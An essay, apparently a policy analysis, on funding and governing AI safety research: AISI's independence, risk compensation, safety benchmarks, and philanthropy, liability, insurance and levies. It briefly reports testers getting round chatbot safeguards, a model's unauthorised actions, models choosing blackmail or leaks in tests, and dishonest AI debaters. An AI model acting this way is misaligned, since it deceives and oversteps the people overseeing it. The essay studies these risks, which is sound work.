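The clearest test of a public body's independence is whether it discloses findings that a company would rather hide. AISI has disclosed some. Its staff told reporters that they had got round the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot, and its researchers published their investigation of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions, which embarrassed both Anthropic and the institute.

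Some of AISI's other warnings are weaker evidence. Its April tests of the first Mythos model examined hacking abilities that Anthropic had already advertised as a reason not to release it. Its November letter to Burnham warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but the passages Burnham read to MPs were about the industry as a whole. Burnham also said that people in the labs had told him intervention was needed, according to the transcript published by Byrne, so some companies may have welcomed the warning.

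AISI also withholds some findings. When journalists watched its staff get the anthrax recipe out of a chatbot, The New York Times agreed not to name the system, for safety reasons. Naming it might have helped an attacker choose which chatbot to exploit. But the secrecy also spared the company some embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell how often the institute withholds a result for a worse reason.

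METR, which is independent of government, had a clearer disagreement with a lab. In November 2026 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be true, and faster rivals might make AI more dangerous, but a company protecting a commercial secret would say the same. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, raised the redactions with Burnham as a reason to doubt that labs would accept independent checks.

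### Is AISI still fit for purpose?

These worries came up in October 2026. On 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions about their work with AISI, and AISI itself appeared last (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Ten days later, in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

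The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praised AISI's work but found the arrangements around it inadequate. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, reports of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The lack of guaranteed action limits the value of even an entirely independent tester. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of a legal power of access, independent verification and a power to stop a release.

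Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do less testing before release and more to develop the British industry that checks AI systems. They also think it should not become a research funder, because it has few technical staff. The risk of capture is another reason to separate funding from testing. The same institute now asks a company for unreleased models, accepts its money for grants and publishes criticism of its products. If a separate body ran the grants, a company angry about a test result would have less opportunity to retaliate through the research budget.

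Separating the funder from AISI has a drawback, because AISI's alignment researchers help applicants improve their projects, but a separate funder could still borrow them as advisers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan might also create a new conflict of interest. The government hopes British firms that check AI systems could earn nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. An institute responsible for helping those firms grow would have a reason to avoid disputes with the labs, which may be among the firms' biggest customers.

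### Safeguards

Several arrangements would make capture harder, but Britain has only some of them.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | In force in Britain, early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled money from many sponsors | One sponsor ending a programme by leaving | Yes for the Alignment Project, although OpenAI provides a fifth; credits for the Biosecurity Lab come from each company separately |
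| Independent selection panels | Sponsors choosing the winners | Partly; reviewers and a moderation board assess proposals, but some advisers have ties to labs |
| Rules on conflicts of interest | Staff favouring a past or future employer | Partly; ARIA's arrangements for Clifford relied on recusal |
| Right to publish | Companies suppressing results | No general legal right |
| Legal right of access | Companies withdrawing models | No |

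Pooling sponsors' money protects a fund from one sponsor's displeasure, but not from preferences that all the sponsors share. Pooling works better if most of the money comes from governments and charities. Selection panels need a published list of members' jobs, investments and board seats, and a rule that nobody judges a proposal that could affect their employer, neither of which would cost much.

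A right to publish would need an exception for dangerous details. For example, a contract could give a company 60 days to fix a fault before the researchers publish. Security researchers already often give software companies time in this way. The company could also ask the researchers to remove instructions that would help an attacker, but someone independent of both sides would decide. Such a rule would have helped in METR's case, where readers could not judge the missing evidence or the reason for removing it.

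The government once promised to give AISI a basis in law, but the aim was to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That approach can deal with a faulty medical chatbot in a hospital, but it doesn't give anyone access to unreleased models for testing.

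Burnham went further on 30 November, when he included independent verification among four principles for international talks and suggested that outside experts might work inside the labs. These experts would see much more than AISI does now, but they would work every day with the people they were checking and might come to think like them. They would therefore need an employer other than the labs, a fixed term and the right to publish.

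Burnham's principles are not law, and a British law would have limited reach, because most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China. Parliament could still make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. If such a law had existed in September, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to choose between refusing the White House's request and delaying their British releases.

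## Could publicly funded safety research make matters worse?

Even a programme free of company influence can't control what labs do with its results. A lab that gets a better safeguard might release the same model with less danger, or it might release a more dangerous model than it otherwise would have. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe several ways in which public support for alignment research could increase large-scale risk. They wrote the paper for governments and foundations, which they still think should support the research.

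### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protective measure has made an activity safer. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies, of cars and other things, found little or no such effect. But the effect can be hard to detect, because drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer.

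Suppose a lab deploys 10 units of AI, where a unit might be a million users, and each carries a 1% chance of a serious accident. The total risk is about 10%. Publicly funded research then halves the risk per unit to 0.5%, and the lab responds by deploying more.

| Deployment after the research | Total risk (10% before) |
|---|---|
| 10 units | about 5% |
| 15 units | about 7.5% |
| 20 units | about 10% |
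| 25 units | about 12.5% |

Total risk rises only if deployment grows by a larger factor than the risk per unit falls. Here the research halves the risk per unit, so deployment would have to more than double. If it grows from 10 units to 15, the public is still safer than before, but gets only half of the risk reduction that the research made possible. More deployment also brings more benefits, so a higher total risk might be worth accepting if the accidents are small, but a higher risk of catastrophe is much harder to justify.

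Competition can make the response stronger among AI companies than among drivers. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* summarises a 2022 model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, in which each company chooses how capable a system to build. A more capable system is more likely to beat its rivals but also more likely to cause a disaster. When a safety breakthrough reaches everyone, each company can keep the same performance at lower risk or accept more risk for higher performance. A company that chooses safety may lose to one that chooses performance, so competition can eliminate the whole safety gain.

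Safety research may help most when companies care least about safety. If companies already build the most capable systems they can afford, they can't respond to the research by building more capable ones, so it reduces the risk. If fear of an accident restrains them, a small improvement in safety may only encourage them to build more capable systems.

Total risk rises in the model only under two further assumptions, that the improvement works at every level of performance and that a particular formula decides who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation calls this outcome highly unlikely in practice. Users of the web app choose the model's numbers, so a funder can't use it to estimate how strongly real labs would respond.

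Competition isn't essential, though. In a one-company model discussed on AI safety forums, total risk can rise under simpler assumptions. Let *k* be the value of what the company already has, *C* the extra value it would get from more powerful AI, and *S* the amount of safety research done by others. Suppose the company avoids catastrophe with probability e^(−*C*/*S*) and loses everything otherwise. It then chooses *C* to maximise

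(*k* + *C*) × e^(−*C*/*S*).

The company's best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*. When *S* rises, the company increases *C* so much that a catastrophe becomes more likely, until *C* reaches the limit of what the technology can offer. If *k* is 1 and that limit is 3, the results are as follows.

| Safety research, *S* | Company's choice, *C* | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
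| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% |

These risks are unrealistically high because the imaginary company is willing to gamble everything, but risk could plausibly rise and then fall as safety improves. If aircraft were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first ones, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers had little to gain from more reckless flying.

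Governments may behave in the same way. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model rival states that can deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer does less good than expected or even increases the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a related model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Research that reduced the danger might therefore prolong a race that the companies would otherwise have stopped.

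Cheaper computing power can also either improve or reduce safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, considers developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. Cheaper computing power makes these developers safer if safety improves faster with computing power than performance does, but otherwise it may make them more dangerous. The Alignment Project's computing credits mostly avoid this problem because they go to particular research projects, so a lab can't spend them on its next product.

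### The dangerous valley

A lab may act sensibly in its own interests and still do harm, because other people bear most of the damage from a disaster. Guest and colleagues call the result a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else.

Suppose a release would earn the developer 10 and be worth 20 to other people. A disaster would cost the developer 100 and society as a whole, including the developer, 1,000. The developer will release the system if the chance of disaster is below 10%, but society as a whole would benefit from the release only if the chance is below 3%.

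| Chance of disaster | Does the developer release it? | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | No | 0 |
| 5% | Yes | 30 − 50 = −20 |
| 2% | Yes | 30 − 20 = +10 |

A grant that lowers the risk from 15% to 5% makes society worse off, but a second grant that lowers it to 2% leaves society better off than at the start. The funder may not know whether more safety research on a given system would make society better or worse off. Guest and colleagues recommend licences, so that a regulator can block a release that is profitable but too dangerous.

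Labs sometimes hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and better safeguards might have led to an earlier release. But safeguards also protect people from models that labs would have released anyway, unless the labs respond by deploying those models more widely.

### Methods that also make models more capable

Some safety research speeds up AI development more directly. Training on human feedback, for instance, made language models much more useful. Guest and colleagues point out that more useful systems earn money for the next round of training, attract rivals and help engineers with their research. Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

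Interpretability research can also produce ideas for better models. One team credited it with inspiring a way to let models process longer texts. Guest and colleagues, who cite this example, doubt that such accidental discoveries matter much, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

Making a model more obedient doesn't always make it safer. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and later trained it to refuse harmful requests. When an outside tester of the early version posed as a radical opposed to AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI never planned to release that version, but a funder who pays only for better instruction-following could make such a model easier to build. A dictatorship would also benefit from research that made its AI system follow its wishes more reliably.

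A programme could also fund capability research by mistake. Applicants have a reason to present their work as safety research, and the distinction between the two is often unclear. Guest and colleagues think this is most likely when a funder gives out large sums under a broad or vague definition of safety.

### What safety tests measure

A safety test may turn out to measure general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked for this problem in a wide range of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety.

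They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then combined each model's scores into one number, using a statistical method that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, in this case about 71%. They ranked the models by this measure of general capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, zero means no relationship, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5%.

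| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving conversational answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Resisting attacks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not repeating a user's opinions back | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

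About half of the benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. The choice of measure could matter as much as the subject. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with the models' accuracy because it also rewards knowing more answers. A measure that isolated errors in confidence had a 20.1% correlation.

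These figures show that a larger model will usually score better on some "safety" tests without any safety research. They don't show that safety methods make models more capable, because testing that would require comparing the same model with and without a method. The study is therefore more useful for helping funders identify problems that may be solved without safety research than for proving that such research is dangerous. It left out areas without established benchmarks, such as the detection of hidden backdoors.

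One result concerns scalable oversight, a large part of the Alignment Project's agenda. Scores on two datasets common in this research, GPQA and QuALITY, had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with capability. Scalable oversight techniques might still work, but a rising score on either dataset would be poor evidence that they do.

Later tests support the distinction between knowledge and behaviour. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured what models believe separately from what they say under pressure, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models a safe tool and a harmful one that could do the same job, and found little connection between general capability and choosing the safe tool. When they gave the harmful tools innocent names, one OpenAI model's rate of misuse rose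 from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the warnings about consequences stayed the same.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. One benchmark asks a model to judge whether records of agents' work are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" scored higher on that benchmark's main measure than five real models did. In a separate test, more capable models were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in invented scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. Such correlations can be unstable, though, as two of the safety benchmarks appeared to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but had almost no correlation across 18.

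### Research that labs do not want is safer to fund

The dual-use objection, that safety research can also make AI more capable, is weaker against research that companies neglect than against research they would pay for themselves, which tends to improve their products. For example, a way to detect collusion between two companies' pricing agents would do little to make a chatbot more capable. Another drawback of funding methods that labs adopt at once is therefore that those methods are more likely to improve capabilities too.

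Research can be risky even if it has little product payoff, as is the case with interpretability. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some sensitive findings only with people who work on safeguards, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. But they admit that secrecy makes research harder to check and build on, and that it will often be a mistake.

### Would fewer accidents mean fewer warnings?

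The forum writers who expect outside money to replace lab spending also argue that research can do harm by preventing small accidents. They reason that governments and the public become more cautious when they see AI go wrong. Research that prevents visible failures would make them less cautious and less demanding of the labs, so in the long run the world may be no safer.

Some writers go further and would prefer alarming but contained accidents before AI systems are able to take power from people, if the labs are likely to reach that point unprepared. They hope governments would respond to such accidents with a treaty. Once systems have that ability, an inadequate safeguard could lead straight to disaster instead of a warning. The writers accept that preventing a takeover would then be very important, and that nobody knows when that point will come.

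Guest and colleagues made a milder version of this argument in 2023 about Bing's chatbot, also known as Sydney. Microsoft could apparently have made it less obviously misaligned by training it on human feedback. Guest and colleagues thought it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because the chatbot did little harm and made more people aware of misalignment. The training might have hidden the problem without solving it for more capable systems.

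The argument depends on whether the research also reduces the underlying danger, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance of a later catastrophe is 10%, a good law would halve it, and each visible accident has a 10% chance of producing that law. With four accidents, the chance of getting the law is about 34%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 8.3%. If research prevents two of the accidents and does nothing else, the chance of catastrophe is 9.1%. But if the research also reduces the underlying danger by a tenth, the chance falls to 8.1%, and the research is worthwhile even without counting the accidents it prevented.

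The argument is therefore strongest against research that makes today's models look better without helping to control more capable ones. It also assumes that the public hears about accidents, that governments respond well, and that small accidents stay small. The nuclear operators' response to Three Mile Island is some evidence that accidents lead to action, but a frightened government may choose a bad law. The forum writers themselves suspect that Covid-19 would have led to better preparation for pandemics if more organisations had campaigned for such preparation beforehand.

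There are also strong reasons to reject the argument altogether. The victims of a preventable accident did not agree to serve as a warning, and nobody can guarantee that an agent which breaks into a software company won't break into a hospital next. Early failures can teach engineers to prevent the larger accidents that the argument expects to make governments act. Most importantly, researchers can produce warnings without waiting for harm. AISI's tests of Mythos informed security experts, and experiments with deliberately flawed models let people see deception in a laboratory. Guest and colleagues want researchers to say clearly whether a method will still work on more capable systems, and they want outside experts to check companies' claims. They don't recommend leaving faults in place.

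### Choosing projects

Research that measures danger is the least likely to backfire. A test that finds a hidden goal gives a lab a reason to wait, adds little to the model's abilities and can alert a government. Such research can still create false confidence if people treat a clean result as proof of safety, so the funder should require researchers to publish how often their tests miss planted faults.

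Funders need to look more closely at how labs will use safeguards. A monitor for agents already in wide use mainly protects the public from an existing danger. A filter that would let a lab release a model it has been holding back might be worth more, or it might lead into the dangerous valley, depending on how much risk remains. A funder can ask outside experts to judge this before awarding the grant.

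When applicants promise a safer model, the funder should ask for results on the same model with and without their method, and for the method's effect on general ability. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such a rule once a benchmark becomes popular. They prefer tests designed to separate safety from capability, as the better measure of calibration does.

Limits on deployment would make safety grants more valuable. In the first example, if a rule held the lab to 10 units, the public would get the whole benefit of the research, and total risk would fall from 10% to 5%.

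## Would philanthropy, liability or levies work better than public grants?

Even if companies underfund safety research, the state need not be the one to pay for it. Donors could pay, courts could make companies pay for the harm they cause, or a law could make every developer contribute to a common fund. These remedies address different causes of underfunding. Labs spend too little partly because rivals use their results (spillover), and grants mainly address this cause. Labs also spend too little because outsiders bear much of the harm from their models, and because a careful lab can lose customers to a faster one (racing).

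### Resolution and its $160 million

In June 2026, researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus founded the nonprofit Resolution, which they first called Sequent. A month later, Resolution announced a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The grant includes $108 million that is firm and $52 million that depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing power it needs. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026).

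The Alignment Project gave 60 projects £27 million (about $36 million) from governments, companies and charities. Coefficient, a single foundation, promised one organisation more than four times as much. It took six weeks to go from the first conversation to a confirmed grant, while the Alignment Project took more than six months to go from launch to a list of winners. But the Alignment Project compared more than 800 applications. Coefficient was faster partly because it held no competition, so nobody knows whether another team would have used the money better.

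The money will fund research that labs mostly neglect. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Irving says the labs do hardly any theory because they have learned from years of success to trust experiments. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, calls Resolution's projects "under-resourced research bets", and his view deserves some weight because he co-founded Anthropic.

One problem the founders want to solve came up when Beth Barnes at OpenAI tested debate as a way of supervising AI systems. She had people argue about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw in it. AI debaters might learn to do the same, and Irving says there is no good solution yet. Resolution hopes to work out mathematically which training methods avoid such failures. Any lab could use the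 answer, so it is a good example of a public good.

Resolution's founders could have joined a lab, which would have given them easier access to the newest models. At its launch, the organisation gave two reasons for staying out. If the research found only obstacles, it would be easier to speak out loudly about them from outside a lab ("We might need to yell"). The founders also feared that the labs' urgent work would gradually pull them away from their own ideas. Irving has since said that the remark about yelling was misleading, because the organisation plans to publish obstacles as it finds them.

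The founders made no similar complaint about government, and Irving urges many safety researchers at the labs to work there. But a nonprofit suits Resolution's plan. AISI's alignment team had focused on bringing new people into the field, whereas Resolution is betting that AI systems can do much of the research. It also needs a lot of computing power and promises salaries well above academic ones.

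The grant may also move existing talent around. Resolution admits it could worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and it does not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. A small part of the money will go to outside researchers, which may help a little.

### Whose money is it?

Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far, so the project could end if the foundation changed its mind. The Alignment Project has more sponsors, but this did not save its second round.

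Coefficient Giving's grants do not depend directly on the fortunes of AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025.

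Future philanthropic funding will depend much more on AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger's figure of roughly $40 billion a year assumes that donors spend a tenth of those assets annually. Resolution hopes to receive some of this money. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

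If the companies' shares lost half their value, the $37 billion a year that Ransohoff's estimate implies would fall to $18.5 billion. If a serious AI accident caused the fall, money for independent research would shrink just when people wanted more of it. The link between donations and share prices could also help, because donations would grow as the companies and their models became more powerful, while government budgets may not grow as fast.

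I think donors' interests are a bigger worry than how much they give. Someone with a fortune in AI shares has a financial reason to fund research that makes models safer to sell, but may hesitate to fund research that supports a pause in AI development. Donors can reduce this conflict by selling their shares before they choose projects, though they may still have the industry's outlook.

Philanthropy also leaves decisions to a small group that voters can't remove. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year in AI safety grants, and that the total will soon pass $1 billion. The political theorist Rob Reich and Berger discussed what such giving means for democracy in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* in July. In the interview with Smith, Berger defends such giving by arguing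 that foundations should pay for things that have a strong ethical case but neither a market nor majority support. He adds that foundations can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators can later hire the people involved.

This is a good argument for philanthropy as an early funder, but philanthropists may not be able to give enough as projects grow. Resolution is looking for a chief operating officer to help raise roughly ten times as much money, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Ten times the present grant would be $1.6 billion, or four-fifths of what Coefficient is on track to give this year to all its causes, which include global health and animal welfare. Only governments and people who have recently made fortunes from AI are likely to have that much to spare.

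Philanthropy addresses the spillover problem in the same way as a public grant, by funding research and giving away the results. It does not make a company bear the cost of the harm its models cause or remove the pressure to release them early.

### Making companies pay for harm

Liability law gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm to others. Suppose that over the next few years a lab's models have a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders $20 billion. The expected damage is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. The lab can ignore that sum if it never has to pay, but if it must pay for all the damage, it has a reason to spend up to $200 million on removing the danger.

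A company can't pay more than it owns, so a lab with $5 billion in assets would treat the same risk as a cost of $50 million. Trout expected this to be a serious problem but decided it was not the main one. In December 2025 he judged that the largest companies could cover a $20 billion claim but that many start-ups might not be able to. Anthropic, one of those start-ups, has since sold shares to the public and is probably better able to pay.

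Trout imagines requiring the heads of OpenAI and xAI to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He doubts they would behave very differently, because they would still be racing. Liability therefore addresses harm to outsiders much better than it addresses racing.

Liability also needs a clear culprit, and an accident involving several companies' AI agents may not have one. It works poorly when many people each suffer a small harm, and no payment could make up for the worst disasters.

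Liability can even discourage research. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care, and courts often judge its care by comparing it with the rest of the industry. Research that shows how to be safer may therefore raise the standard every company must meet. Strict liability avoids this problem because a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

Even if the law works perfectly, one lab's safety research can still benefit other labs that didn't pay for it. Suppose three labs each face the $200 million expected cost, and a new safety method would halve the danger for all of them. It would save each lab $100 million but cost $250 million to develop. Together the labs would save $300 million, so the research is worthwhile even before counting benefits to anyone else, but no lab would pay for it alone.

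### One insurer for all the labs

Trout proposes using insurance to deal with harm and spillover together. If one insurer covered all three labs, it would save the whole $300 million in claims, so it would have a reason to spend the $250 million. Car insurers similarly developed crash tests long before the American road safety regulator did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

A law would have to create this market, since insurers dislike covering rare disasters and overconfident companies buy too little insurance. Trout would require the few most advanced developers to buy insurance only against specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. Each policy would cover at least about $2 billion. Companies could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because each lab would then bear its own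 risk again.

Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for about 6% to 10% of that amount, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. He expects insurers to stop offering cover much beyond $500 million. Governments would therefore encourage the labs to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide joint cover if the labs did not. A mutual returns any surplus to its customers, so the labs would gain directly from research that prevented claims.

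The insurer's conditions could also ease the pressure to race. If every leading lab had to meet the same minimum standard to get insurance, none would lose customers to the others by meeting it. Developers outside the law's reach could still undercut them.

Whether insurers would fund research depends heavily on how much damage they cover. In the example, a policy that paid only the first $2 billion of a $20 billion accident would have expected claims of $20 million per lab. Halving the chance of an accident would then save the insurer $30 million across three labs, while the method costs $250 million. A mandate at the bottom of Trout's range might therefore lead insurers to pay for inspections and small improvements but not for major research, unless each lab also had to pay for the rest of the damage itself.

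Trout, who works for an AI insurer, also says insurers would not fund speculative new ways to build general AI that have no bearing on their customers' current products. He expects them to support research on controlling untrustworthy agents, dangerous-capability tests and possibly interpretability. Labs already do a fair amount of this work, so Trout still considers public grants essential.

Insurers also have a mixed record with new dangers. In Trout's case studies, they priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Covid-19 business closures surprised them. Once they noticed a danger, they managed it much better. A model with a hidden goal may be harder to price, because nobody has a record of past losses. Some insurers reduce claims in ways that don't reduce harm, such as hiring lawyers who hide damaging information.

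### Levies and industry consortia

A levy is a compulsory charge that pays for a particular purpose. For example, a government could charge each large developer a small share of its revenue and give the money to an independent research fund. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. A 0.1% charge would raise about $68 million a year from Anthropic alone, or about three-quarters of AISI's stated annual budget.

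A levy would cost taxpayers nothing directly. The companies would probably pass some of the cost on to their customers, who at least benefit from the products. The levy would also stop developers from relying on each other to pay, as they can when they contribute voluntarily to the Alignment Project. A government could even use it to fund research that costs more than the companies together would gain from it, as in the earlier example of three firms.

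A charge on revenue would not make a lab more careful, however, because a safe lab and a reckless one with the same sales would pay the same. The United States has a similar charge on oil, a fixed tax per barrel that supports a fund for victims of spills. Trout expects such compensation funds to encourage carelessness unless strict rules accompany them, because companies know the fund will pay. A research levy would avoid the worst of this problem because it would not pay for accidents.

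The best working precedent for shared industry funding is the American nuclear operators' safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The operators also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to help set each operator's premium. Operators therefore have a financial reason to join INPO and to do well in its inspections.

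When the operators pay also seems to matter. In 1975 Congress made all of them share the cost of any very large accident, payable only after the accident. Trout points out that this did not lead them to form a mutual or an effective safety body. They formed both after Three Mile Island, when they also began to pay premiums in advance. The accident probably had more influence than the payment rule, so the sequence is weak evidence for the effect of either.

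Trout credits INPO with raising safety across the industry. INPO grades operators and relies mostly on pressure from other members. It once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Nobody knows how many accidents would have happened without INPO.

AI companies would find this harder to copy. Most American electricity companies of the time had their own territories, so they lost few customers by helping each other, whereas frontier labs compete for the same customers. The labs would also need protection from competition law before they could agree on safety conditions. Trout thinks their existing association, the Frontier Model Forum, is still very far from resembling INPO.

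INPO mainly spreads good practice in a mature industry, while much of the neglected AI research is uncertain and many years from use. AI companies that controlled a similar body's budget would probably vote for research that helped them soon. A levy that paid into a fund with independent managers would suit basic research better, although the companies might still try to capture it.

### What only a government can do

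Most of these remedies depend on the state. Courts need liability law, insurers need a mandate that companies buy coverage, and a levy requires the power to tax. Philanthropy doesn't depend on the state, but a foundation cannot compel a lab to open its newest models to independent researchers.

Governments also hold classified information. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI had three advantages over the labs: it was close to the national security side of government, whose help people need to understand some of the risks; it was close to policymakers; and other governments were more willing to listen to it. When AISI took research by METR and similar groups to another government alongside its own research, officials paid more attention than they would have paid to those groups alone.

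Racing between labs is the problem that most needs government. Irving thinks that safe training methods may turn out to be slower and more expensive than unsafe ones. He suggests that a lab could accept a method two to ten times slower during a temporary pause, but not during a race. A foundation could pay someone to invent such a method, but it could not give labs the time to use it. Irving guesses that fewer than ten people, including lab heads and a few national leaders, could agree to slow down. He adds that no lab head wants to go first.

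Governments can also act for people with no stake in the companies. A donor chooses which causes to support, an insurer cares about claims, and a consortium answers to its members. Someone who owns no AI shares and never uses a chatbot can still vote. This safeguard is imperfect, since voters may care more about jobs or electricity bills, and people abroad have no vote.

Some useful public work costs less than a large grant programme. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that governments announce which research gaps matter most and subsidise researchers' access to frontier models. Both steps would help private donors spend their money well. O'Brien and colleagues still want larger coordinated programmes for multi-year work on the security of AI systems.

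| Remedy | Spillover | Harm to outsiders | Racing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public grants | Repairs it for the research they fund | Reduces it only if labs use the results | Little effect | Unsteady budgets, and money for work that labs would do anyway |
| Philanthropy | Repairs it for the research it funds | Reduces it only if labs use the results | Little effect | Few decision-makers, with growing dependence on AI wealth |
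| Liability | Leaves it in place | Makes the company pay, up to what it owns | Little effect | Needs a clear culprit, and acts after the harm |
| Compulsory insurance with one shared insurer | Repairs it for research that prevents insured losses | Makes companies pay in advance, up to the policy limit | Helps if all rivals must meet the same conditions | Weak on new dangers, and no money for speculative research |
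| Levy on developers | Repairs it, because all of them pay | Little effect unless riskier companies pay more | Little effect | Companies may try to control the fund |
| Voluntary consortium | Repairs it among members | Helps where an accident would hurt the whole industry's reputation | Helps only while rivals keep to the agreement | Companies can stay out, and may act only after a disaster |
| Legal power over access and release | Little effect | Lets a regulator block dangerous releases | Strongest remedy, if other countries cooperate | Stops at the border, and officials may lack expertise |
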